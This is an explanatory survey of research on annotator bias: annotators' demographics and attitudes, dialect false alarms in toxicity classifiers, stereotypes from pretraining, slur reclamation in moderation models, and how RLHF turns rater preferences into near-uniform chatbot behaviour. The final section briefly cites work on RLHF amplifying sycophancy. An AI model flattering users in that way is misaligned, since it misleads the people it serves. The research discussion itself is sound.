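Workers who follow clear rules also reproduce the prejudices of whoever wrote them. Miceli and Posada found a task in which workers judged whether images were racist. The researchers considered one image, a meme, plainly antisemitic, but the client had told workers not to count such content as racism. If every annotator follows that rule, they will all agree, and neither a model of annotator error nor a more representative pool of annotators will reveal a problem. Outsiders could still object to the rule if the client published it.

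## Do annotators' backgrounds change the labels they give?

In the running example, 70% of village readers and 30% of city readers find the "village genius" comment toxic. Those figures are invented, and most of the gaps researchers have measured between real groups are much smaller. A company worried about a skewed annotator pool needs to know whether groups give different labels on average. But predicting one person's label, as the jury system does, depends on how much that person's group reveals about them, which can be almost nothing even when groups differ on average.

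### Attitudes and identities in toxicity ratings

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 US crowdworkers to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words but no slurs. The participants then answered questions about their politics, identity and attitudes. One set measured racist beliefs, meaning denial of racial inequality or resentment of minorities.

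For the five anti-Black posts, the main associations were:

| Characteristic of the annotator | Rating of offensiveness | Rating of racism |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | r = −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | r = 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | r = −0.39 | r = −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | r = −0.44 |
| Women compared with men | d = 0.32 | d = 0.34 |
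| Black compared with White | d = 0.30 | not significant |

Here r is a correlation, and d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. Converting both into shares of the variation in offensiveness ratings makes them comparable. Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation, gender for 2–3% and race for about 1%. The figure for race is low partly because only 13% of the participants were Black. On the five-point scale, Black participants rated these posts 3.85 on average and White participants 3.59.

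Attitudes therefore predicted ratings far better than demographics did, but partly because the attitude questions overlap with the rating task. Someone who denies that racial inequality exists is almost bound to see less racism in a post complaining about the lack of a white history month. Annotators also answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so some may have answered in a way that fitted their ratings.

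The associations changed with the type of post. Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, but rated the posts with swearing as more offensive (r = 0.17). People with stronger racist beliefs rated the posts in African American English as slightly more racist (r = 0.09). Black and White participants did not differ reliably in how offensive they found those posts, although Sap and colleagues had expected White participants to find them more offensive. Error models such as GroupAnno can't capture these differences between types of post, because they give each group a single effect on how often its members catch toxic comments. A group that is lenient about racism and strict about swearing would look average.

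A second study was closer to an ordinary labelling job, with 571 posts, 173 annotators and six ratings per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts, and more conservative annotators again gave higher ratings to posts in African American English. The coefficients were modest, between about 0.13 and 0.21 in absolute value. Weaker results were to be expected, because the researchers now measured each attitude with one question and predicted single ratings. In the first study they used each person's average over five posts, which cancels out much of the noise.

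### Ratings from a representative sample

Pei and Jurgens, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, studied more than toxicity. Their 2023 dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people on Prolific, in samples that match the US population in sex, age and race. Different groups rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, rated the politeness of emails, rewrote emails to be more polite, and answered questions about a passage.

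Black annotators rated the same comments 0.29 points higher on the five-point offensiveness scale than White annotators did. People aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. The widest racial gap was 0.59 points, between Black and Hispanic annotators. Men's and women's offensiveness ratings did not differ significantly. Annotators with a college degree rated politeness 0.15 points lower than those who had only finished high school, and women rated it 0.04 points lower than men did.

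Some of these differences are less certain than they look. Each person rated 50 comments or emails, and the regression that Pei and Jurgens describe allows for differences between items but not between individual annotators. It therefore treats 50 ratings from one unusually strict person as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. If stable differences between people made up a tenth of the variation the regression leaves unexplained, the correct margins of error would be about 2.4 times as wide as the published ones. With those wider margins, the gap between the oldest and youngest annotators on offensiveness would mostly remain distinguishable from chance, at least for those aged 60 to 64, but the gap between Black and Asian annotators would not.

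Pei and Jurgens also compared their offensiveness ratings with the comments' original scores. White annotators' average ratings correlated with the original scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian annotators' at only about 0.4. They took this as a sign that the original annotators were mostly White. But group size alone could produce most of the gap. A representative US sample contains many more White people, so the White averages rest on more ratings per comment and contain less noise. Suppose six White annotators and one Black annotator rate each comment, and race has no effect on their ratings. With the low individual agreement in this dataset (a score of 0.29), a correlation of 0.66 for the average of six people would fall to about 0.42 for one person.

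### Judgments of chatbot safety

Comparing groups fairly is easier when everyone labels the same items. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had annotators label the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 US annotators, aiming for a balance of ages and racial groups, and removed 19 for careless work. The other 104 each answered 16 safety questions about every conversation. If an annotator answered "yes" to any question, such as whether the reply could cause harm, their overall verdict was recorded as "unsafe".

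*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation from these data in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70% called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. The history of lynching makes the difference easy to understand. But the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and with groups this small, chance alone would produce an equally wide gap in a handful of 350 conversations.

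Homan and colleagues' wider analysis covered 1,340 conversations and 252 annotators from the United States and India. They used a multilevel model, which can account for the tendency of ratings by one person, or of one conversation, to resemble each other. They found that race and gender mattered in combination, especially for South Asian and East Asian women. A model that simply added an effect for race to an effect for gender would miss this. Indigenous and South Asian annotators also reacted more strongly than others to how harmful a conversation was. Only ten annotators were Indigenous, so a few unusual people could have strongly influenced the result for that group.

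Groups also differed in how much their members agreed with each other, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine annotators ranked highest on a standard measure of reliability, while White annotators ranked highest on the share who chose the most popular answer. The second measure doesn't correct for chance agreement, so a group that nearly always answers "safe" will score well on it.

Professional background also made a large difference. Aroyo and colleagues found that the crowd's majority verdict differed from that of in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In most of these, the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so part of the gap may come from knowing the rules, as in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

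### When gender makes no detectable difference

In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues looked for differences between the labels men and women gave in four existing datasets. Annotators had rated the emotions in headlines, the similarity of words, the sentiment of short texts, and whether the author of a passage believed a given statement. To see whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the annotators' genders up to 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed more than the real ones.

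Only one of 11 such tests was significant. In the sentiment data, men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often than women did, while women more often chose neutral or extreme ratings. Even that result is doubtful, because Biester and colleagues looked at charts of the answers before deciding which difference to test. They also checked whether annotators agreed more with their own gender than with the other, and found no significant difference in any dataset.

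These results don't show that gender never matters. Only three men and three women rated the headlines, and six people can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference. But the sentiment data had more than 1,400 annotators and the other two datasets had several hundred each, so a large difference in those tasks would probably have shown up.

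Other researchers may have found more differences between annotators because of the subject of the text. Biester and colleagues point out that earlier work often concerned hate speech and racism, where some annotators belong to the group under attack. Word similarity and sentiment tasks have no such target. But Sap and colleagues found a gender difference in how annotators labeled anti-Black posts, so the target's identity can't be the whole explanation.

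### When the answer can be checked

When groups rate offensiveness differently, it is hard to tell from the ratings whether they differ in opinion or in accuracy. Accuracy is easier to judge when the task is drawing a box around a pedestrian. In *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) recruited 210 people on Mechanical Turk, 30 from each of seven ethnic groups. Each person drew boxes around the five marked road users in each of ten street photographs.

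The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the reference box by the total area the two covered. For example, two squares 10 units wide, one shifted sideways by one unit, share 90 of the 110 square units they cover and score 0.82. The annotators' ethnicity accounted for 8% of the variation in these scores after allowing for sex, and for 11% of the variation in a second measure that also checked the object's label. With seven groups of this size, chance alone would account for about 3%. Sex had no significant effect.

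It is unclear why the groups differed, because Haliburton and colleagues did not separate the effect of ethnicity from the effects of country, equipment or experience with the software. Recruitment may also have played a part. Only 2.4% of people who answered the screening questionnaire said they were South East Asian, against 64% who said they were White, so the researchers had far fewer candidates for some groups and more reason to worry about false answers. They warn readers not to conclude that any ethnic group is better at labelling in general. A company that wants accurate boxes would do better to test each person with gold questions than to choose people by ethnicity.

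POPQUORN's reading test gave a similar result. Annotators highlighted the words in a passage that answered a question, and Pei and Jurgens scored the overlap with the official answer from 0 to 1. People with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those who had finished only high school, and Black and Hispanic annotators scored 0.09 and 0.15 lower than Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens connect these gaps to unequal education in the United States. But the score also drops when people highlight a few words too many, which was a common reason for imperfect answers. In eight of the 50 cases the researchers checked by hand, the annotators had found the right answer and the official one was wrong.

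In their other experiment, Haliburton and colleagues asked 98 people to guess the incomes of strangers from photographs and to rate how warm and competent the strangers seemed. The annotators' ethnicity accounted for 14% of the variation in income guesses, compared with about 7% expected by chance. The ethnicity of the person in the photograph accounted for 27%, and its effect on guessed income did not differ significantly between groups of annotators. Annotators from different backgrounds seemed to share many of the same stereotypes, so a more varied pool would not remove them.

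### From group averages to individuals

Suppose that many people rate a comment's toxicity from 1 to 5, and that their ratings follow a bell curve in each group:

| | City annotators | Village annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share who rate the comment above 3 | 46% | 54% |

With 1,000 people in each group, the gap between the averages would be more than four times its standard error, so a researcher could fairly report a highly significant difference. Yet the two curves overlap by 92%. If we picked one person from each group at random, the villager would give the higher rating only 56% of the time. If we guessed that every villager would rate the comment above 3 and every city person below 3, we would be right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

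The ecological fallacy is assuming that a group's average describes its individual members. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of White annotators, who in earlier research were more likely on average to label African American English as toxic. This doesn't mean that any particular White annotator will.

With a gap this small, a skewed pool of annotators also does little harm. If 80% of them came from cities, their average rating for this comment would be 2.94, compared with 3.0 for an evenly divided population. The gap in the running example is large enough to make a person's group useful for predicting their label, since a guess based on group would be right 70% of the time.

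### Do demographics improve predictions?

Orlikowski and colleagues tested this on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators, a sample of the dataset that Gordon and colleagues used for their jury system. They started with the multi-task model of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, which has a separate output layer for each annotator. They inserted another layer before the output layer, shared by all annotators of the same gender, and then did the same for age, education and sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random.

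The extra layers brought no significant improvement. For male annotators, the average F1 for toxic and non-toxic labels was 68.0 out of 100 without group layers, 67.7 with them, and 67.6 with random groups. For female annotators, the figures were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. But every model already had labels from the annotators whose answers it had to predict. The experiment therefore shows that gender or age adds little once we have seen about 20 of a person's labels, but not whether those attributes would help with someone whose labels we haven't seen. It also tested only one attribute at a time.

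Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, addressed both points. They combined five datasets into one called DEMO, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. It includes POPQUORN's ratings of offensiveness and politeness, the DICES safety ratings, and the sentiment data in which Biester and colleagues found a gender difference. The fifth task was to rate how intimate a tweet was. The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's label from one of four inputs:

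- the text alone
- the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education
- the text and an ID number for the annotator
- the text, the attributes and the ID number

The researchers first divided the data by text, so the model had to predict labels for new texts by people it had seen in training. Adding the attributes improved predictions on all five tasks. Adding the ID number improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the ID number made no difference. When the researchers instead divided the data by annotator, so that everyone in the test was new to the model, the attributes gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

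Rare profiles explain how both results can hold. In the intimacy data, 16 annotators were White women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a multiracial man aged 40 to 44 with a college degree. If that man tends to avoid high ratings, the model can learn his habit from his training labels and apply it to new texts. One person's habit then looks like a pattern among multiracial men in their forties. To check this, the researchers compared annotators with unique profiles to those with the most common ones. They found the largest gains for unique profiles and no consistent gains for common ones.

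They mention another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their labels more. A model also could have learned only so much about groups from so few people. In the safety task, when the test used new annotators, the model trained on 86 others. If those 86 were split evenly into two groups, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between the groups would be smaller than its standard error. But the attributes did not help much in the sentiment task either, which had 1,036 training annotators.

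### The case for richer profiles

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that one attribute at a time says too little about a person, and that models with a separate layer for each annotator need more labels per person than crowdsourced datasets usually have. Their own model uses political ideology and sexuality as well as age, gender, race and education. Depending on the dataset, it also uses details such as income, parenthood or the importance of religion. It works in four steps:

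1. Turn the annotator's attributes into a list of ones and zeros.
2. Convert that list into a position in an abstract space.
3. During training, move two annotators' positions closer if they gave the same text the same label, and further apart if they gave it different labels.
4. Combine the position with the text to predict the annotator's label.

Zhang and Çöltekin tested the model on a hate speech dataset and on toxicity labels from the same source that Orlikowski and colleagues had used in 2023. The first row of the table is a simple calculation from the number of positive labels in each test set:

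| Method | F1 for hate speech | F1 for toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Label every text hateful or toxic | 0.598 | 0.618 |
| Text only, trained on majority labels | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Separate output for each annotator, no profiles | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Profiles, without step 3 | 0.681 | 0.634 |
| Profiles, with all four steps | 0.725 | 0.645 |

The rise from 0.608 to 0.725 starts from a score barely better than flagging everything would get. On toxicity, even the full model does only slightly better than flagging everything. F1 depends on the cut-off between yes and no, but the profile models also did better on a measure that covers all cut-offs. However, the methods without profiles were weak baselines. One had about ten training labels per annotator in the hate speech data, and the other was trained on majority labels but tested on individual ones.

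The choice of language model mattered too. When the researchers used RoBERTa to process the text, the text-only method scored 0.702 on hate speech and the full profile model scored 0.710, a difference well within the variation between runs. On toxicity, the profile model still scored slightly higher, at 0.645 against 0.613.

The study also doesn't rule out the identifier explanation, because Zhang and Çöltekin split their data by text. Of the 2,316 annotators in the hate speech dataset, 2,315 appear in the training data, so at most one of the 2,263 people in the test can have been new to the model. Richer profiles also make people easier to identify. Eight levels of education, six age groups, three genders and a yes or no for being White and for being straight allow 576 combinations, and political ideology and income multiply that number. Longer profiles should work better whether profiles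 help by describing people or by singling them out.

Zhang and Çöltekin also found that annotators with the same education or ideology were close together in the trained model's space more than twice as often as chance would predict. They read this as a sign that these attributes shape people's judgments. But the model derives annotators' positions from their attributes, so people who share attributes would tend to be close together before training. Comparing the trained model with an untrained version would show how much the labels added to this clustering.

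There are still reasons to take their claim seriously. DEMO has no information on political ideology, which Sap and colleagues found to be a much better predictor than race. Ideology is closer to an attitude than to a demographic category, so it could help where age and gender don't. An annotator ID is also less useful when the model has only about ten labels from each person, compared with about 30 in DEMO's intimacy and sentiment data. In the experiment by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, demographics did improve predictions, while annotator IDs made them worse than predictions from the text alone.

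A useful test would be to swap whole profiles between annotators at random. Each profile would be as rare as before, and each annotator would keep their new profile throughout, but it would no longer describe them. If the model did equally well with the swapped profiles, it would be using them as identifiers. Orlikowski and colleagues ran a similar control in 2023, but with single attributes.

The decisive experiment would use annotators and texts that are both new to the model, and would compare a model given the annotators' true profiles with a text-only model trained on the same individual labels. Identifying individual annotators from the training data wouldn't help predict labels from new ones, so any improvement would have to come from patterns shared by people with similar profiles. Running the test with and without political ideology would show whether demographics contribute anything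 of their own. Zhang and Çöltekin could start without any new training by reporting their model's score separately for the 891 of 2,656 test annotators in the toxicity data who never appeared in training.

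## Do classifiers learn the bias of their annotators?

A toxicity classifier learns which features of a text tend to go with the label "toxic". If annotators misread a dialect and often flag harmless posts written in it, the classifier learns to treat the dialect's words as evidence of toxicity. It then uses those words to classify posts no annotator has seen.

Suppose annotators label 20% of harmless posts in one dialect as toxic, but only 5% of harmless posts in standard English. The odds of a "toxic" label are then 1 to 4 for the dialect and 1 to 19 for standard English, so the dialect multiplies the odds by 4.75. If the classifier combines this factor with the evidence from the rest of the post, a post that it gives a 30% chance of being toxic in standard English would get a 67% chance in the dialect. A site that removes everything above 50% would remove only the dialect version.

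### A perfect score with a 20% false-alarm rate

Now take 1,000 harmless posts in the dialect. In 200 of them, the writer uses a word that is affectionate among speakers of the dialect, but the annotators think it is an insult and label those posts toxic. One classifier learns to flag the word. Another has somehow learned what the word means and flags nothing. The company tests both on 1,000 new posts of the same kind, which the same annotator pool has labelled with the same mistake:

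| | Classifier that flags the word | Classifier that understands the word |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the pool's labels | 100% | 80% |
| Agreement with speakers of the dialect | 80% | 100% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 20% | 0% |

If the company goes by the pool's labels, it will choose the worse classifier, however many posts it tests.

A classifier can make a mistake more or less often than its annotators did. If the 200 wrong labels were scattered at random, no particular word would predict them, and the classifier would give each post in the dialect a 20% chance of being toxic, which is too low to flag. But if annotators mislabelled 60% of the posts containing the affectionate word, the classifier would probably flag every post with that word.

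The company can find the problem by using test labels from people who speak the dialect, or by comparing the classifier's scores for posts that mean the same thing in two dialects, which requires no toxicity labels. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool from Alphabet's subsidiary Jigsaw. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, scored 95%.

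### False alarms on African American English

African American English is a variety of English used by many Black Americans and some other people. Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to have the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (r = 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (r = 0.35).

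The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false alarms, meaning tweets it called offensive or abusive when the crowdworkers had not. "White-aligned" is their term for vocabulary typical of White users:

| Training data | False alarms, African American English | False alarms, White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection ("offensive") | 46.3% | 9.0% |
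| Larger collection ("abusive") | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy did not reveal this. The classifier trained on the smaller collection correctly classified 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the White-aligned tweets. The figures imply that crowdworkers had labelled at least 87% of the African American English test tweets offensive, so a classifier could score well by flagging nearly every tweet in that dialect.

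These false alarms also differ from the ones in the example of the affectionate word, because Sap and colleagues counted them against the crowd's own labels. They therefore don't include harmless tweets that the crowd had wrongly called offensive. The classifier was exaggerating a pattern in the labels, in addition to any mistakes it copied. A company can detect this exaggeration with its existing labels if it calculates false-alarm rates separately for each dialect.

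Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 56 million other tweets. The one trained on the smaller collection gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for White-aligned tweets. In a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for White authors. The researchers acknowledge that treating these gaps as bias requires assuming that the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups.

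The result extends beyond these two collections. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets.

### Could the choice of posts explain it?

A classifier can learn to associate a dialect with abuse even if every label is correct. Abuse is rare, so researchers often search for it. The search for the smaller collection started from 1,000 terms in an online database of hate speech, and crowdworkers judged only 17% of the resulting tweets to be neither offensive nor hateful. If a search finds tweets in a dialect mainly when they contain an offensive term, the training data include few of the dialect's ordinary tweets, and the classifier learns to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse.

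*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites research from 2018 showing that identity terms can also become false signals of toxicity when they appear too often in abusive training examples. On HateCheck, a set of short hateful and harmless test posts, four models from 2021 or earlier handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, but were right about only 18% to 40% of harmless posts in which people used a slur for their own group. Sabadin and colleagues suggest a similar reason, that the models had seen plenty of friendly swearing in training but few friendly uses of slurs.

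The choice of posts and the annotators' mistakes can also reinforce each other. If a search collects mostly posts with the affectionate word, a misunderstanding of that word will affect much of the training data, even though it affects few everyday posts.

### Same posts, different annotators

Researchers can isolate the annotators' effect by keeping the posts fixed and changing only who the annotators are or what they know. Sap and colleagues did this with 1,351 tweets on Mechanical Turk. One group of workers saw only the tweets. Another also saw each tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race directly. In each group, five workers labelled each tweet.

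When workers saw only the text of tweets in African American English, 42.5% of their labels marked the tweet as one that could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when they knew the dialect and 30.1% when they considered the author's race. Thinking about race also made workers less likely to say that a tweet offended them personally, but knowing the dialect had no significant effect on that answer. The tweets were the same, so the choice of posts can't explain the drop.

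About three-quarters of the workers were White, and some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also had no labels from speakers of the dialect to show which answers were more accurate. The researchers didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so we don't know how much of the improvement would have carried over to its predictions.

In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) compared classifiers trained on labels from different demographic groups. They used the Wikipedia comments on which Liu and colleagues tested GroupAnno, keeping those that at least six people from each of two groups had checked for personal attacks. For each group, they trained 20 classifiers, each on labels from six of the group's annotators chosen at random for each comment. All the classifiers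 in a comparison started from the same language model and learned from the same comments, so any systematic difference between them had to come from the labels.

For annotators' first language, the average F1 scores were:

| Training labels from | Tested on native speakers' labels | Tested on non-native speakers' labels | Tested on mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.816 |
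| Non-native speakers | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.764 |

The classifiers trained on native speakers' labels did better on both groups' labels. They caught more of the attacks and raised few extra false alarms. If the two groups only had different opinions about what counts as an attack, each group's classifiers should have done best on that group's labels. Al Kuwatly and colleagues conclude that native speakers are generally better at recognizing personal attacks in English.

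Age and education also made a difference. On mixed labels, classifiers scored 0.883 with labels from annotators over 30 and 0.863 with labels from younger ones. They scored 0.873 with labels from people with at most a high school education and 0.839 with labels from people with more. Men's and women's labels produced no significant difference.

The differences for language, age and education were all highly significant, but the 20 classifiers in each group shared the same comments, only 509 of which were in the language test. The significance tests therefore show that the differences were consistent across training runs, but not that they would be the same size with other comments.

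Other experiments that kept the texts fixed also found that changing the labels alone can change a classifier. The predictions of Kern and colleagues' classifiers changed with the layout of the annotators' screens, and PAIR's simulated classifiers became less well calibrated when the annotator pool was skewed. The missing experiment would involve training the same model on labels collected with and without information about dialect, then testing both versions against the judgments of people who speak the dialect, which would combine the approaches of Sap and Al Kuwatly.

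### Testing on new annotators

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found a related problem in tests of language understanding, where crowdworkers wrote both the examples and the answers. A few people often write most of such a dataset, and a model that learns one writer's habits can use them as clues to the answers. One annotator wrote 24% of the examples in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and the language model BERT could recognize that person's writing with an F1 of 0.8.

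To test whether models learn the bias of their annotators, Geva and colleagues evaluated them only on examples written by people whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, they did this for five groups of five writers and compared the results with those on random test sets of the same size. Accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for every group. On two other datasets, it was lower in only about half of the comparisons.

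The new writers might have written harder questions. To check, the researchers took annotators who had written many examples and moved 10% to 30% of each one's work into the training data. If the questions were only harder, accuracy on the rest of that annotator's examples should have changed little. On OpenBookQA and another dataset of commonsense questions, it rose by 10 to 20 points. On the largest dataset, with about 400,000 examples by 380 people, it barely changed, so difficulty probably explains the gaps there.

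Geva and colleagues recommend that no annotator contribute to both the training and test data. This prevents a model from scoring well by recognizing individual annotators, but it won't reveal a bias that the two groups of annotators share.

Ding, You and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, tested models against a larger and more varied set of people. They took 500 short clips of people talking on video, from a dataset with three labels per clip, and collected about 15 new labels for each. Three models, trained on the original labels, had to say whether the speaker's attitude was positive or negative. The researchers then weighted the new annotators by age and gender in different ways and recalculated accuracy:

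| Labels used for the test | MulT | MAG-BERT | MAG-XLNet | Original human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 79.1% | 81.1% | 86.1% | 100% |
| New labels, weighted to be closest to the originals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 76.6% | 81.8% |
| New labels, weighted to match the US population | 77.0% | 75.6% | 75.4% | 80.6% |
| New labels, weighted to be furthest from the originals | 72.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% | 78.5% |

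MAG-XLNet beat the older MulT by seven points on the original labels, but trailed it by 1.6 points, or eight clips, on labels weighted to match the US population. The newer model's advantage seems to have come largely from predicting the original annotators' labeling habits.

Demographics explain only part of this. MAG-XLNet lost 9.5 points when the researchers switched to the new labels weighted to be closest to the originals, and only another 1.2 when they weighted them to match the US population. The new annotators had written instructions instead of the original training videos, which may have changed their answers. MulT's gap of nearly five points between the closest and furthest weightings is a worst case, because the researchers chose the weights to make the labels as different as possible. Some of the gap may be noise from weighting small groups heavily. The original human labels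 also matched the new ones less well under the furthest weighting.

### Stereotypes and pretraining

A classifier may have biases before it is trained on annotators' labels. Most classifiers are built on language models already trained on large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. If that text associates a group with hostility, the classifier may make the same association.

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) looked for stereotypes at several stages. First, 857 US adults rated eight social groups, such as immigrants and Muslims, on traits including friendliness and intelligence. They then labelled 56 posts that mentioned the groups. Participants labelled about 3% more of the posts about a group as hate speech for each additional point of competence they saw in it on an eight-point scale. The researchers suggest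 that people are quicker to protect groups they respect.

The researchers also trained three kinds of classifier on the 27,665 Gab posts used for the multi-task model. All three raised more false alarms about groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. The BERT classifiers flagged every harmless post that mentioned bisexual people, but only 3% of those that mentioned Buddhists.

The classifier study didn't measure its annotators' stereotypes, so it doesn't show that the classifiers learned them. The researchers estimated each group's stereotype from how closely its name was associated with words for warmth and competence in Wikipedia text. The 18 people who labelled the Gab posts were trained research assistants. They identified less hate speech in posts about groups stereotyped as competent, which is the opposite of the pattern among the US adults. The researchers suggest that this could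 reflect the assistants' training and backgrounds, or which groups Gab users attack.

Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because one of the three classifiers, a simpler model that counted words, had no pretraining and also raised more false alarms about groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. Its false alarms were less strongly linked to competence than those of the other two classifiers, but about as strongly linked to warmth as those of one of them. It remains hard to separate the effect of the labels from that of the choice of posts.

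Pretraining probably matters more for today's much larger models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that filters for pretraining data disproportionately remove African American English, leaving it in only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which used no toxicity labels for this task, all six language models tested were more likely to continue tweets written in the dialect with standard English than with more dialect. Human judgments can add to the problem later. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports a bias against the dialect in reward models.

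### Newer moderation systems

Many newer moderation systems are language models that apply a written policy. Mistaken labels could influence these systems less, because a developer can tell them that a word may be friendly. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general language models, most released in 2024, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur in each post was derogatory or reclaimed, meaning that the community was using it for itself with pride or affection.

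The systems' agreement with the community's majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, for which nearly every system scored below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only when the prompt included definitions. WildGuard, which was built mainly to check requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

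The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems, because annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the community, while some systems received only the post. It also tests slurs, so it doesn't show whether Sap and colleagues' results for dialect still hold. Sabadin and colleagues ran a broader test in 11 languages. They compared how well five open systems, including two current moderation models, and individual native speakers could tell harmful posts from harmless ones that looked similar. The systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language.

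False alarms on harmless community language have therefore persisted, but neither study shows how much annotators contribute to them, because both tested finished systems that differ in pretraining, training labels and policies.

Correcting the policy helped some systems in Chance and Chang's test, though not always by improving their understanding. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 for recognizing reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the average likelihood it gave that a post broke the rules fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. A platform that made this change would remove fewer harmless posts, but it could also miss more abuse aimed at the same communities.

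## Do raters' preferences and blind spots shape language models?

Unlike a toxicity classifier, which learns to reproduce labels, a chatbot learns to write replies that people would choose over others. If those people, often called raters, modestly prefer some trait in a reply, the chatbot can end up showing it nearly every time.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

Suppose a user pastes the "village genius" comment into a chatbot and asks how to respond. Reply A treats the comment as teasing and suggests a joke. Reply B treats it as an insult and suggests reporting it. Among raters, 70% prefer A and 30% prefer B.

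The reward model gives each reply a score, r. The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of winning. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, trained their reward model to reduce the average of −ln P over all comparisons, where P is the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. If d is the gap between the two scores, the average in our example is

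0.7 × ln(1 + e^(−d)) + 0.3 × ln(1 + e^d)

This is lowest when the formula gives A a 70% chance of winning, which happens when d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

The reward model preserves the disagreement, because anyone can convert the gap of 0.85 back into 70%. The minority's preference disappears in the next step, because a chatbot that simply maximizes reward would always give A, even if the gap were 0.01.

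Developers usually soften this with the penalty λ for moving away from the starting model. As in the example of raters under strain, ideal training multiplies the starting odds of A by e^(d/λ), the formula behind *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). For a model that starts out giving each reply half the time, the result is:

| Penalty strength λ | Odds of A multiplied by | Share of replies that are A |
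|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 84% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 99.98% |

At λ = 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split. OpenAI used λ = 0.02 for InstructGPT, which in theory would multiply the odds by more than 10¹⁸. Real training stops long before that point, so the formula predicts the direction of the change but not its size.

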